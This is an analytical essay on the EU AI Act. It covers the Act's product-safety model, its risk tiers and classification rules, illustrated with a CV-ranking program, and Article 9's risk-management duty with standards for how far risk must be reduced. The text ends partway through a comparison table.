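# The EU AI Act's risk tiers and what conformity assessment can establish about uncertain harms

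## The AI Act's aims, actors and product-safety model

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers AI across the economy, from software that scores exams to components of surgical robots, and it binds companies that offer AI in Europe wherever they are based. The Act bans a few practices, imposes detailed requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and sets no specific rules for the rest. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which are large models that developers can build into many systems, including products such as ChatGPT. Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, it must pass a conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating whether it meets the Act's requirements.

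How much passing a conformity assessment shows depends on the kind of failure. Tests readily reveal some failures, but others are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary length, and some have never occurred to anybody. The Act takes its assessment procedure from law that European legislators developed for physical products, and much of what passing can show follows from that origin.

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, her introduction to the text, identifies two concerns behind the Act, one protective and one commercial. The first was that existing legislation left gaps in the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, especially the rights to privacy and non-discrimination. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives the example of a job applicant rejected by an AI system. Nobody may be able to find out why the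 system made its decision, so it is hard to tell whether the decision was unfair. The second concern was that member states would write their own AI rules and fragment the single market. The Act therefore bars national restrictions on AI unless it expressly authorises them. A system that passes the Act's test may circulate throughout the Union, and no country may require a stricter one.

### The New Legislative Framework

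Smuha calls the Act product safety legislation "at heart". Recital 9, one of the numbered statements of reasons that open the Act, ties the rules for high-risk systems to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common method for regulating goods.

Under what Commission officials now call the Old Approach, legislators wrote detailed technical rules into the laws themselves. Deli-Vidács (2024), in *The Blue Guide*, dates the change to the New Approach to 1985. Laws would then contain only "essential requirements", and harmonised standards, which are technical documents from the European standards bodies, would hold the details. The 2008 framework kept this split and added common rules on conformity assessment, on the accreditation of the bodies that assess, and on checks of goods already on the market. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* lists thirty laws that follow this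 template, including the AI Act and those on toys, lifts, fireworks, pressure vessels and medical devices.

Toy regulation shows roughly how the method works. The law sets a general requirement that a toy not endanger the children who play with it. A standards body turns this into measurable criteria, such as the minimum size of a detachable part or the pull a seam must withstand. The manufacturer tests the toy, or pays an independent body to do so, keeps a technical file and signs a declaration that the toy conforms. It then affixes the CE mark and may sell the toy in every member state. Public authorities mostly act afterwards, when they check goods on the market and can order a correction or withdrawal. The CE mark is therefore primarily the manufacturer's own statement. According to the European Parliament's summary, the 2008 legislation includes common rules on the responsibility of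 those who affix it.

The AI Act applies each of these steps to software. The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk-management system, govern its data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, arrange for human oversight, and achieve accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy figure for a program that ranks job applicants, but leaves such details to standards.

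The Commission has evaluated the framework as a whole, drawing on almost 200 replies to a targeted consultation and 125 to a public one. It judged the method effective at keeping Europe's product laws coherent. The main weakness it found was the limited relevance of certain elements to present-day products, and it suggested exploring an update to deal with digitalisation and complex value chains. AI systems are digital and have complex value chains. A hiring tool, for example, may use a model from one company, data from another and an interface from a third.

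### Who does what

Suppose a software firm builds a program that ranks job applications, and a bank buys it to fill vacancies. The firm is the provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority for a non-personal purpose. Most duties before release fall on the provider, which also states the system's intended purpose. The system's classification and assessment both depend on that statement. The job applicants have no role in the assessment, but they can complain to an authority if they believe someone has broken the rules.

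A notified body takes part in assessing some systems. It is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments, and it may assess only the types of system that its designation covers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and added a list of codes for these types. Some codes refer to product laws, some to biometric systems and some to the underlying technology. The last code is for "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI", so an organisation can seek designation for technologies that the list does not describe.

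Once a product is on the market, the main public actor is the market surveillance authority, a national body that checks products and can order their correction or withdrawal. Fines under the Act can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models for the whole Union. The Omnibus extended its supervision of AI systems to include, with some exceptions, systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company or group developed both, and systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. The Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems. If one of them needs third-party assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that too. The same institution therefore assesses the system before sale and supervises it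 afterwards, whereas separate organisations do those jobs for ordinary products.

### From proposal to postponement

When the Commission adopted its AI strategy in 2018, it set up a High-Level Expert Group to write ethics guidelines and did not plan a new regulation. According to Smuha, the Commission changed course because the group pointed out legal gaps, civil society demanded binding duties, and some companies wanted legal certainty. The Commission published a White Paper in February 2020 and a full proposal in April 2021.

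The proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Council (the member states' governments) and the European Parliament were still working on the text. The negotiators then added a chapter on such models. They reached a compromise in December 2023 and signed the Act in June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its rules were due to apply two years later.

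The requirements for high-risk systems never met that date. Parliament adopted its position on the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June; the two presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. (The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service, gives 29 May as the day of adoption, but the text in the Official Journal carries the June dates.) The calendar now looks like this:

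| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, general-purpose models and governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application; enforcement of the rules then in effect |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
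| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices |

The delay is sixteen months for Annex III and a year for Annex I. In recital 2 of the Omnibus, the European Union legislators attribute it to late standards and late national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected. In recital 40, they add that guidance and national authorities were also missing, and conclude that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification and jeopardised the effective application of the rules. The European Parliament's timeline records only one published harmonised standard by October 2026.

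These reasons concern readiness, since there were still too few of the people and documents through which a provider would demonstrate conformity. Neither recital suggests that the requirements themselves are poorly suited to AI. Recital 2 also states that the level of protection will not be reduced, which is hard to reconcile with the transitional rules. A provider that has lawfully placed even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling that type and model without certification under the Act as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes. As of December 2026, no provider is yet required to put a high-risk system through the Act's conformity assessment. The procedure therefore has no track record, and any judgement of it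 has to rest on its design and on experience with other products.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The Act's method depends on its definition of risk, which is much like a product engineer's. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The two are usually multiplied, although the Act prescribes no formula. If a part fails in one unit out of 10,000 each year, and each failure injures one person, then a million units will injure about 100 people a year. The manufacturer and the regulator can then argue about whether 100 is too many. But if the failure rate is known only to lie between one in 1,000 and one in ten million, the same million units might injure anywhere from 1,000 people a year to one person a decade, and that range is too wide to settle whether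 the risk is acceptable.

Severity is also hard to assess. Recital 5 of the Act lists psychological, societal and economic harm alongside physical injury. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, cites the legal scholar Julia Black's point that such harms have no common measure, so anyone who ranks them must judge whose interests matter more.

Environmental regulators met the problem of missing probabilities long before AI. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the conclusions of a 2001 study of hazards on which authorities acted late, separates three states of knowledge, and the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, from the sequel of 2013, has examples of each:

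- Risk in the strict sense, where people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them. The agency's example is asbestos dust from 1930 onwards.
- Uncertainty, where people can name the harm but have no adequate basis for a probability. From 1965 scientists suspected that antibiotics in animal feed would breed resistance in humans, and could not say how likely this was.
- Ignorance, where the harm itself has occurred to nobody. Before 1974 no one suspected that CFCs, the gases in aerosol cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer.

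"Uncertain harm" is a convenient name for both harms of unknown probability and harms of unknown form. A harm can change category as people learn more about it. The CFC problem became one of uncertainty in 1974, when researchers proposed a mechanism for ozone depletion. Johnson & Johnson removed CFCs from its aerosols in 1977, eight years before anyone discovered the ozone hole. A single product can also belong to two categories at once. Asbestos appears a second time in the agency's table, under ignorance, because mesothelioma, a cancer caused by the same dust, was an unknown effect until 1959. An inspector in the 1940s could have confirmed that a factory met every dust limit meant to prevent the known disease, but the inspection would have provided no information about the risk of mesothelioma.

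A method built for machines and toys works well for risk in the strict sense. Fry traces the formula of probability times impact to mechanical problems, in which the desired outcome was clear and the reliability of each component was measurable. Long experience of accidents has shown how a lift's cables, brake and doors fail, and a standards committee can write a test for each failure. When the probability of a harm is unknown, the committee can still name the failure mode (the particular way a system goes wrong), but it has no firm basis for deciding what test result is good enough. The agency accepts that safety factors and scenario analysis help here, but holds that they do not make up for the missing probabilities. The method fails earlier for a harm that nobody has thought of, because there is no requirement, standard or test to apply.

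Recital 37 of the Omnibus lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the dangers that the high-risk requirements address. Fry goes further and argues that we cannot meaningfully speak of risks for some AI systems, because both the harms and their probabilities are unknown. That seems right for parts of the field but too sweeping for much of what the Act covers. The provider of a hiring program can count how often it ranks women below equally qualified men, but may not know how it will handle a kind of CV that did not exist when it was tested. Whether the harms and their probabilities are known therefore depends on the failure mode, and can vary within a single system.

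A clean test record is easy to misread in these conditions, because it is evidence against only the harms that the tests could have detected. Vets in Britain identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986, and the government reassured the public by pointing to the absence of evidence of harm. Research to verify that cows did not pass the disease to their calves began only in 1989, and eventually showed that they did. The agency calls this a classic case of mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm".

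The agency recommends responding to ignorance with long-term monitoring and with technologies diverse and adaptable enough to limit the damage from surprises. The New Legislative Framework's checks after sale are a form of monitoring, but they begin once people are already using the product. Monitoring also has to measure the right things. The scientists who found the ozone hole were doing curiosity-driven research for another purpose, which the agency calls "hardly a reassuring reflection on the status of deliberate monitoring".

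## How a system is assigned to a risk tier

Only high-risk systems go through conformity assessment, so a provider has to classify its system before anyone can assess it. If the provider chooses too low a tier, or if the correct tier is too low for the system's dangers, the system isn't held to the high-risk requirements.

Guides to the Act usually count four tiers: prohibited, high-risk, subject to transparency duties, and minimal. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) counts three, because legal scholars have argued that the transparency duties are not a separate level of risk. Three seems the better count, since a high-risk system that interacts with people is subject to both sets of duties.

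A provider can treat classification as a sequence of tests. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the wording these tests have had since July 2026. The tests apply only to AI systems, which infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

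Under Article 6(5), the Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification, with examples. It published a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. According to a compliance vendor's guide, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised the final version by the end of the year. As of early December, that deadline has not passed. The Commission's readings below therefore come from the May draft, so they predate the July amendments and could change. They are also not binding, since only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

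### Prohibited practices

Article 5 now prohibits ten practices. It bans AI that manipulates people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, exploits their age, disability or poverty, or scores them on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It also bans predicting from a person's profile alone whether they will commit a crime, building face databases by untargeted scraping, inferring emotions at work or in education, and using biometric data to deduce traits such as race or religion. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions. The two newest bans concern sexual images.

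Only some of these bans depend on harm. Manipulation is illegal where it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so someone has to judge how likely harm is. Scraping faces for a recognition database is illegal whether or not anyone is harmed. A system that falls under an exception to a ban usually moves down one tier. For example, an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, but the European Commission then classes the system as high-risk.

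### Products and safety components

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, which Annex I lists. A system is high-risk if it is both such a product, or a safety component of one, and subject to a third-party conformity assessment under the product law. The European Commission considers the assessment condition met even if the manufacturer may assess its own product by following harmonised standards, because the choice of assessment route does not change the tier.

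A system can be a safety component in two ways. The first is that it has a safety function, like a camera system that detects a person in a robot's work area and stops the machine. The second is that its failure could endanger people or property, whatever the system is for. The European Commission gives the example of a program that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. A program that learns when the household wants heating is not a safety component, because its failure would cause only discomfort or a higher bill.

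The European Parliament and Council narrowed the term in the Digital Omnibus, on the ground that the old definition was unclear and might make too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Three new paragraphs follow this up:

- Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
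- Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.
- Article 6(1c) disregards third-party assessments that a product needs only for other reasons, such as radio interference.

The change is smaller than it looks, because Article 6(1b) still covers the gas appliance. But that paragraph mentions health and safety, not property, so an optimisation program whose failure could wreck a machine without hurting anybody may no longer be in the high-risk tier.

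The failure test is unusual because it depends on how the system behaves, not just on the provider's description of its purpose. The European Commission names system architecture and "failure modes and effects" as the key evidence, and does not count a theoretical possibility of failure. The test works only for failure modes that somebody has identified. If nobody has noticed that an efficiency program can disable a protective valve, the provider will classify the program as harmless in good faith.

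Annex I divides products into two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in Section A products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Section B includes cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment. AI in these products can be classified as high-risk, but the requirements apply to it only through each sector's own laws. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. For the products that remain in Section A, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where sectoral law already protects people well enough to replace particular duties.

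### The listed uses

Most systems that judge people are not products with a safety law of their own. Article 6(2) makes them high-risk if their purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas:

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
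| Education | Deciding admissions; detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Filtering job applications; monitoring workers' performance |
| Essential services | Scoring individuals' credit; ranking emergency calls by priority |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration and border control | Helping officials examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges apply the law; influencing how people vote |

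A system in one of the Act's listed areas is high-risk only if its specific use is also listed. The European Commission treats the list of uses as exhaustive, and small differences in purpose or user can change the classification. A system that scores individuals' credit is high-risk, but one that detects financial fraud is not. Software that traces money laundering for the police may fall under law enforcement, but such software falls outside that area when an accounting firm uses it to meet its own legal duties, because the firm is acting on its own behalf.

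Classification under Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This gives the provider considerable control, which the European Commission has tried to limit. If a provider markets a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the advertising promotes the excluded use. If a provider splits a system into modules that look harmless on their own, the Commission classifies the combination as one system, and it applies the same rule to linked AI agents. Human review of the output does not take a system off the Annex III list. A customer that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

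### Exemptions

A system with a listed purpose can still leave the high-risk tier. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm and sets out four conditions, of which a system need meet only one:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as a finished text.
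- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. Checking a teacher's grading for inconsistencies is an example.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files or finding the legal provisions that a caseworker will need.

Although the Act uses the words "significant risk", the European Commission reads it as requiring no assessment of a particular system's risk beyond the four conditions. A system that meets one of them is exempt even though some risk may remain. By the same logic, a system that meets none is high-risk even if its provider could show that it almost never goes wrong.

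The one fixed limit on the exemption is that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling, a term from data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. Simply grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count, because it may not involve any prediction or judgement about them.

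The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the required entry, but the European Parliament and Council kept the registration requirement, arguing that it remained crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. Authorities can request the written assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But the database only helps them find systems whose providers acknowledge a listed use. A provider that believes its system falls entirely outside Annex III does not have to register it, so an authority would have to discover a mistake by other means.

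### Transparency duties and everything else

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a way that machines can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. These duties deal with deception and set no standard for whether a chatbot's answers are correct.

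The remaining systems have no mandatory safety requirements under the Act, though providers may adopt voluntary codes. In every tier, providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so they no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### One program, several tiers

The program that ranks job applicants' CVs is an AI system because it infers an order of merit from the documents it receives. No prohibition in Article 5 covers ranking applications on their merits, and no product law in Annex I covers recruitment software. But point 4(a) of Annex III lists systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

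The European Commission describes almost exactly this program in its examples. The tool compares CVs with a job description or past hiring data and produces scores, a "top 5" or labels such as "high fit". It is high-risk even though recruiters may overrule it, because its rankings are a primary input to the decision and could disadvantage candidates of a certain gender or with disabilities.

None of the exemptions fits. Ranking involves a value judgement, so it is not a narrow procedural task, and a specific evaluation of a candidate is more than preparation. There is no completed human decision for the program to improve or check. Even if one of the exemptions did fit, the program would still be high-risk because it evaluates people's suitability for work from their personal data, which is profiling. The provider can change this classification only by changing what the program is for.

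The other recruitment tools that the Commission discusses show how far such a change can move it:

| Purpose of the program | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rank applicants for a recruiter | High-risk | Evaluates candidates and profiles them |
| Extract information from CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | Does not materially affect selection |
| Confirm that applicants belong to the bar association | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
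| Look for bias in past hiring, using anonymised data | Exempt | Detects patterns in completed decisions |
| Look for deviations in hiring while evaluating the recruiters | High-risk | Profiles the recruiters |
| Suggest improvements to an applicant's own CV | Not a listed use | The applicant controls it, outside the selection process |
| Answer new employees' questions about company policy | Not a listed use; transparency duty if a chatbot | Does not affect access to work |
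| Infer employees' emotions from their faces | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons | Article 5 |

Small differences in how a system is used can determine whether it is high-risk. A program that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is not on the list if the jobseeker runs it and only they see the results. If an employment agency uses a similar program to suggest vacancies to jobseekers, the system is high-risk because it affects which jobs people see. The Commission has also not fully settled its own categories. In the draft, it calls the CV database a narrow procedural task but cites the point of Article 6(3) that covers preparatory tasks.

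The same model could power every program in the table. The tier depends on the influence a program is meant to have over people, so a provider could determine it without running any tests. An excellent ranking program and a badly biased one are both high-risk, and only the later conformity assessment, if it works, distinguishes them.

### The missing calculation

The Act defines risk without giving a formula for calculating it. Gasiola and colleagues looked for one in Commission documents, from the 2021 impact assessment to the recent guidelines, and found no specific methodology. They also show that each part of the definition can be read in several ways, so the same system can fall above or below a threshold depending on the reading.

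The probability of harm depends on which event is counted, so a provider can quote whichever accurate figure suits it. Suppose a fault in a ranking program causes it to wrongly reject one applicant in 100,000. The probability of harm is then 0.00001 per application. If employers use the program to process a million applications in a year and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrongful rejection is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, which is above 99.99 percent.

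The probability is even harder to estimate for an event that nobody has observed. As Gasiola and colleagues point out, a provider that relies only on observed frequencies may put it at zero, while one that starts from a prior estimate will not. Under the first approach, a provider benefits from collecting little data. A cautious provider could instead use the upper end of the plausible range, but the classification rules don't require this.

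Different harms have no common measure of severity. In 2021 the Commission itself held that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Courts sometimes value them in money, as when the EU's court in *Bindl v Commission* awarded a man €400 for an unlawful transfer of his personal data, but it is hard to imagine a similar valuation of damage to democracy. Gasiola and colleagues think much of the assessment can be done with an ordinal scale, which ranks harms without measuring how much worse one is than another.

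The last difficulty is the word "combination". The obvious reading is expected risk, in which one multiplies the probability P(E) of each harmful event E by its severity s(E) and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Suppose one system has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a harm of severity 1,000, so its expected risk is 1. A second has an even chance of causing a harm of severity 5, so its expected risk is 2.5. A regulator who sets the threshold at an expected risk of 2 would regulate only the second, although the first could do far more damage. A "severity-first" regulator would set aside harms below a certain severity, say 100, and consider probability only for the rest, and so would examine only the first system.

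Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly puts severity first, while also weighing a system's benefits and the costs of regulation. This explains the lists well, since the ban on live facial recognition by police does not depend on how probable harm is, and Annex III lists uses in which mistakes are serious. Their argument is weaker for the exemptions, where they suggest that a listed system may leave the high-risk tier if harm proves improbable. The Commission's draft does not allow this, because low probability is not one of the four conditions for exemption.

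The same disagreement affects their main warning, which is that providers who choose the method can engage in "risk hacking" by picking one that puts their system in a lower tier. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. On the Commission's reading, the provider of a CV-ranking program gains nothing by adjusting a probability, because the program's classification doesn't depend on one. The provider would have to slant the description of the program's purpose instead. The warning applies more strongly to the bans that depend on likely harm, and to risk management after classification, where the provider does have to estimate probabilities.

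Defenders of fixed lists can reply that the lists avoid this argument. A start-up can read Annex III before it writes any code, and a regulator does not have to win a dispute over statistics before the rules apply. The European Commission says that the exhaustive list keeps the rules targeted and proportionate, and that classification has the same effect in all member states. Lists can also cover harms of unknown probability, so legislators could include asylum decisions without first knowing how often AI would get them wrong.

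I find this reply strong as far as it goes, but the certainty is incomplete.

The draft chapter on Annex III runs to nearly 150 pages, and much of it depends on phrases such as "materially influence", whose meaning is open to dispute. The Annex III list also misses harms that legislators did not foresee or chose to leave out, because an unlisted use falls by default into the tier with no safety requirements, however risky it is.

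### How the lists grow

The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can extend it without a new law. Under Article 7 it may add a use in one of the eight existing areas if the use poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. It must consider eleven criteria, including how widely people use the system, whether those affected can opt out, and how easily the outcome can be reversed. Another criterion is whether the system has already caused harm or given rise to significant concerns, as shown, for example, by reports or documented allegations. The Commission can therefore act before harm is proven, but it needs some supporting evidence. It must also compare the risk of the new use with the risks of those already listed, again without a set method.

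Covering a harm outside the eight areas requires an act of the European Parliament and Council, as does any new prohibition. For example, the original Act had no specific rule against "nudification" systems, which produce fake intimate images of real people. The closest rule was the duty to label deepfakes, which does little to help the person depicted. The Parliament and Council banned these systems in July 2026, along with systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and cited the "widespread use" of such systems since they had adopted the Act.

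Legislators already knew of this harm, so it was not a case of ignorance like the ozone hole. In May 2024, a month before they signed the AI Act, they had adopted a directive on violence against women that requires member states to criminalise sharing such fakes. They did not add the tools themselves to the AI Act's list until two years later, through a law whose main purpose was simplification.

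The new ban also departs from the Act's reliance on stated purpose. A provider breaks it by offering a system intended to make such images, or a general image generator that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and reproducibly make them without significant technical modification. Describing the product as a photo editor does not exempt the provider, so somebody has to find out what the system can do and how well its safeguards work. Under recital 12, safeguards are acceptable if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, but the recital gives no figure for what is sufficient.

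## The duty to identify and reduce foreseeable risks

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to look for the ways the system could harm people, reduce the risks it finds, and decide whether what remains is acceptable. The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for acceptable risk or specify how thorough the provider's search must be. The assurance that a finding of conformity provides depends a good deal on how providers, standards bodies and courts settle those two points.

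### What the ten paragraphs require

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official online text, has ten paragraphs. The first tells the provider to set up, document and maintain a risk management system. The second describes a continuous process that runs for the whole life of the product and has four steps. For the firm that sells the CV-ranking program, they might look like this:

- (a) Identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the program as intended. The program might mark down women who took parental leave.
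- (b) Estimate and evaluate the risks under intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Recruiters might treat an advisory score as an automatic cut-off.
- (c) Evaluate other risks that come to light in data from monitoring after release.
- (d) Adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks identified in step (a).

Misuse here means use outside the intended purpose that results from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It can be intentional or unintentional, according to the draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Step (d) refers back only to step (a), which mentions only intended use, so on a literal reading the firm would have to evaluate the cut-off problem but would not have to address it. That reading is hard to sustain because Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated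 pursuant to paragraph 2", which include risks from misuse.

Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development or design, or by giving adequate technical information. The limit is sensible, since a software firm cannot correct a bank manager's prejudices. But read literally, it also has the odd effect of excluding serious risks that nobody knows how to reduce, such as a model's bias against certain surnames that no known technique removes.

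A better reading still counts such a risk under Article 9(5), which requires both the risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk, meaning whatever remains after the provider has taken its measures, to be acceptable. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of guiding questions for providers of hiring tools, includes the question of whether there are foreseeable risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce. A provider that answered honestly would at least record the surname problem.

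Article 9(4) deals with how measures affect one another. To check for ethnic bias, for example, the firm may need more personal data, which creates a privacy risk. Under Article 9(5), the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and finally inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. The firm might hide employment dates from the model, flag doubtful rankings for a recruiter to check, and explain in the instructions which jobs the program doesn't suit.

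The remaining paragraphs require providers to test against thresholds set in advance and to consider people under 18 and other vulnerable groups. Providers that already run risk procedures under other EU laws may combine them with these steps.

The risk that remains after these measures must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but the provision does not specify who judges it. In practice the provider decides first, and an assessor or authority may review the decision later. Judging the overall risk is harder than judging each risk separately because it means combining unlike harms, such as privacy breaches and discriminatory rejections. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models tend to decide on risks one at a time, and often have no method for combining them or do not state it. A hiring-software firm has no obvious advantage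 over these developers in combining risks.

### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The Commission's proposal of 2021 was stricter on paper. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, compared it with the amendments that the Council and Parliament wanted while the three institutions were still negotiating. Set beside the final text, the main differences are these:

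| Question | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks must the provider identify? | Known and foreseeable | Reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
| How far must design reduce them? | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
| What about the remaining risk? | Judged acceptable | Reasonably judged acceptable | Judged acceptable |
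| Does the provider weigh measures against benefits? | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Do outside experts and stakeholders take part? | Not mentioned | When relevant | Not mentioned |

The Council proposed the limit in Article 9(3). It also wanted to confine the Article to the risks "most likely to occur", which would have excluded rare harms however severe, but the final Act does not include that phrase.

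The Commission took the words "as far as possible" from the EU's rules on medical devices, but its AI proposal left out those rules' definition of the phrase. The definition requires reducing risk as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Guidance on devices gives the example of an electrosurgical unit. Lowering its power too far would make it safer but ineffective, so the rules don't require it.

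The Commission had also read the phrase strictly. In 2010 it objected to the international standard on device risk because the standard let manufacturers consider cost. The standards body then clarified that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the organisations that certify devices reported that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the cost calculations in a separate document. In practice, assessors came to accept "state of the art" measures as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible, and "state of the art" seemed to mean the industry's current good practice.

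That is a weak reference point for a young industry whose practices change with competition. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's 2023 announcement that it would, for openly commercial reasons, "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept.

It isn't clear how much the new wording changed, since neither "technically feasible" nor "as far as possible" mentions cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought Parliament's phrase workable only if lawyers interpreted it narrowly, in light of the surrounding references to reasonableness. The negotiators then kept some of those references, such as "reasonably foreseeable", and dropped others, including "reasonably judged" and the weighing of benefits. So it is still unclear from the text whether a provider may refuse a feasible safeguard because it costs too much. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification don't resolve this,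 and Bollard, King and colleagues noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) that its guidance on compliance duties was still to follow in May 2026.

### Four standards for when to stop

Lawyers and engineers have proposed four ways to decide how much risk reduction is enough. Here, C is the yearly cost of a safety measure and ΔR is the yearly harm it is expected to prevent, both in euros.

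- **As far as possible.** The provider adopts every measure that works, whatever C is.
- **As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).** The provider adopts a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The leading English explanation is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case of 1949. As a formula, the measure is compulsory when C ≤ k × ΔR, where k is greater than 1. Some regulators let k rise with the size of the risk.
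- **Cost-benefit.** The provider adopts a measure when C < ΔR.
- **Risk-utility.** The provider compares the harm that remains with the benefits of the system as a whole. This decides whether to sell the system at all, so it can supplement any of the other three.

Suppose employers put a million applications a year through the CV-ranking program. In one case in 1,000 it misreads an unusual layout and wrongly rejects a qualified applicant. Put the loss to the applicant at €5,000, a figure invented for the example, since the Act doesn't supply one. Then:

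Expected harm before = 1,000,000 × 0.001 × €5,000 = €5 million a year

The firm can add a human check of every CV that the program reads with low confidence. The check costs €2 million a year and catches 80 percent of the errors:

Expected harm after = 1,000,000 × 0.0002 × €5,000 = €1 million a year

The check prevents €4 million of harm for €2 million, so the first three standards all require it. They differ on the next measure, a second, independent reading of every CV. This would halve the remaining errors and prevent another €500,000 of harm, at a cost of €1.2 million.

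| Standard | Must the firm add the second reading? |
|---|---|
| As far as possible | Yes, because it works |
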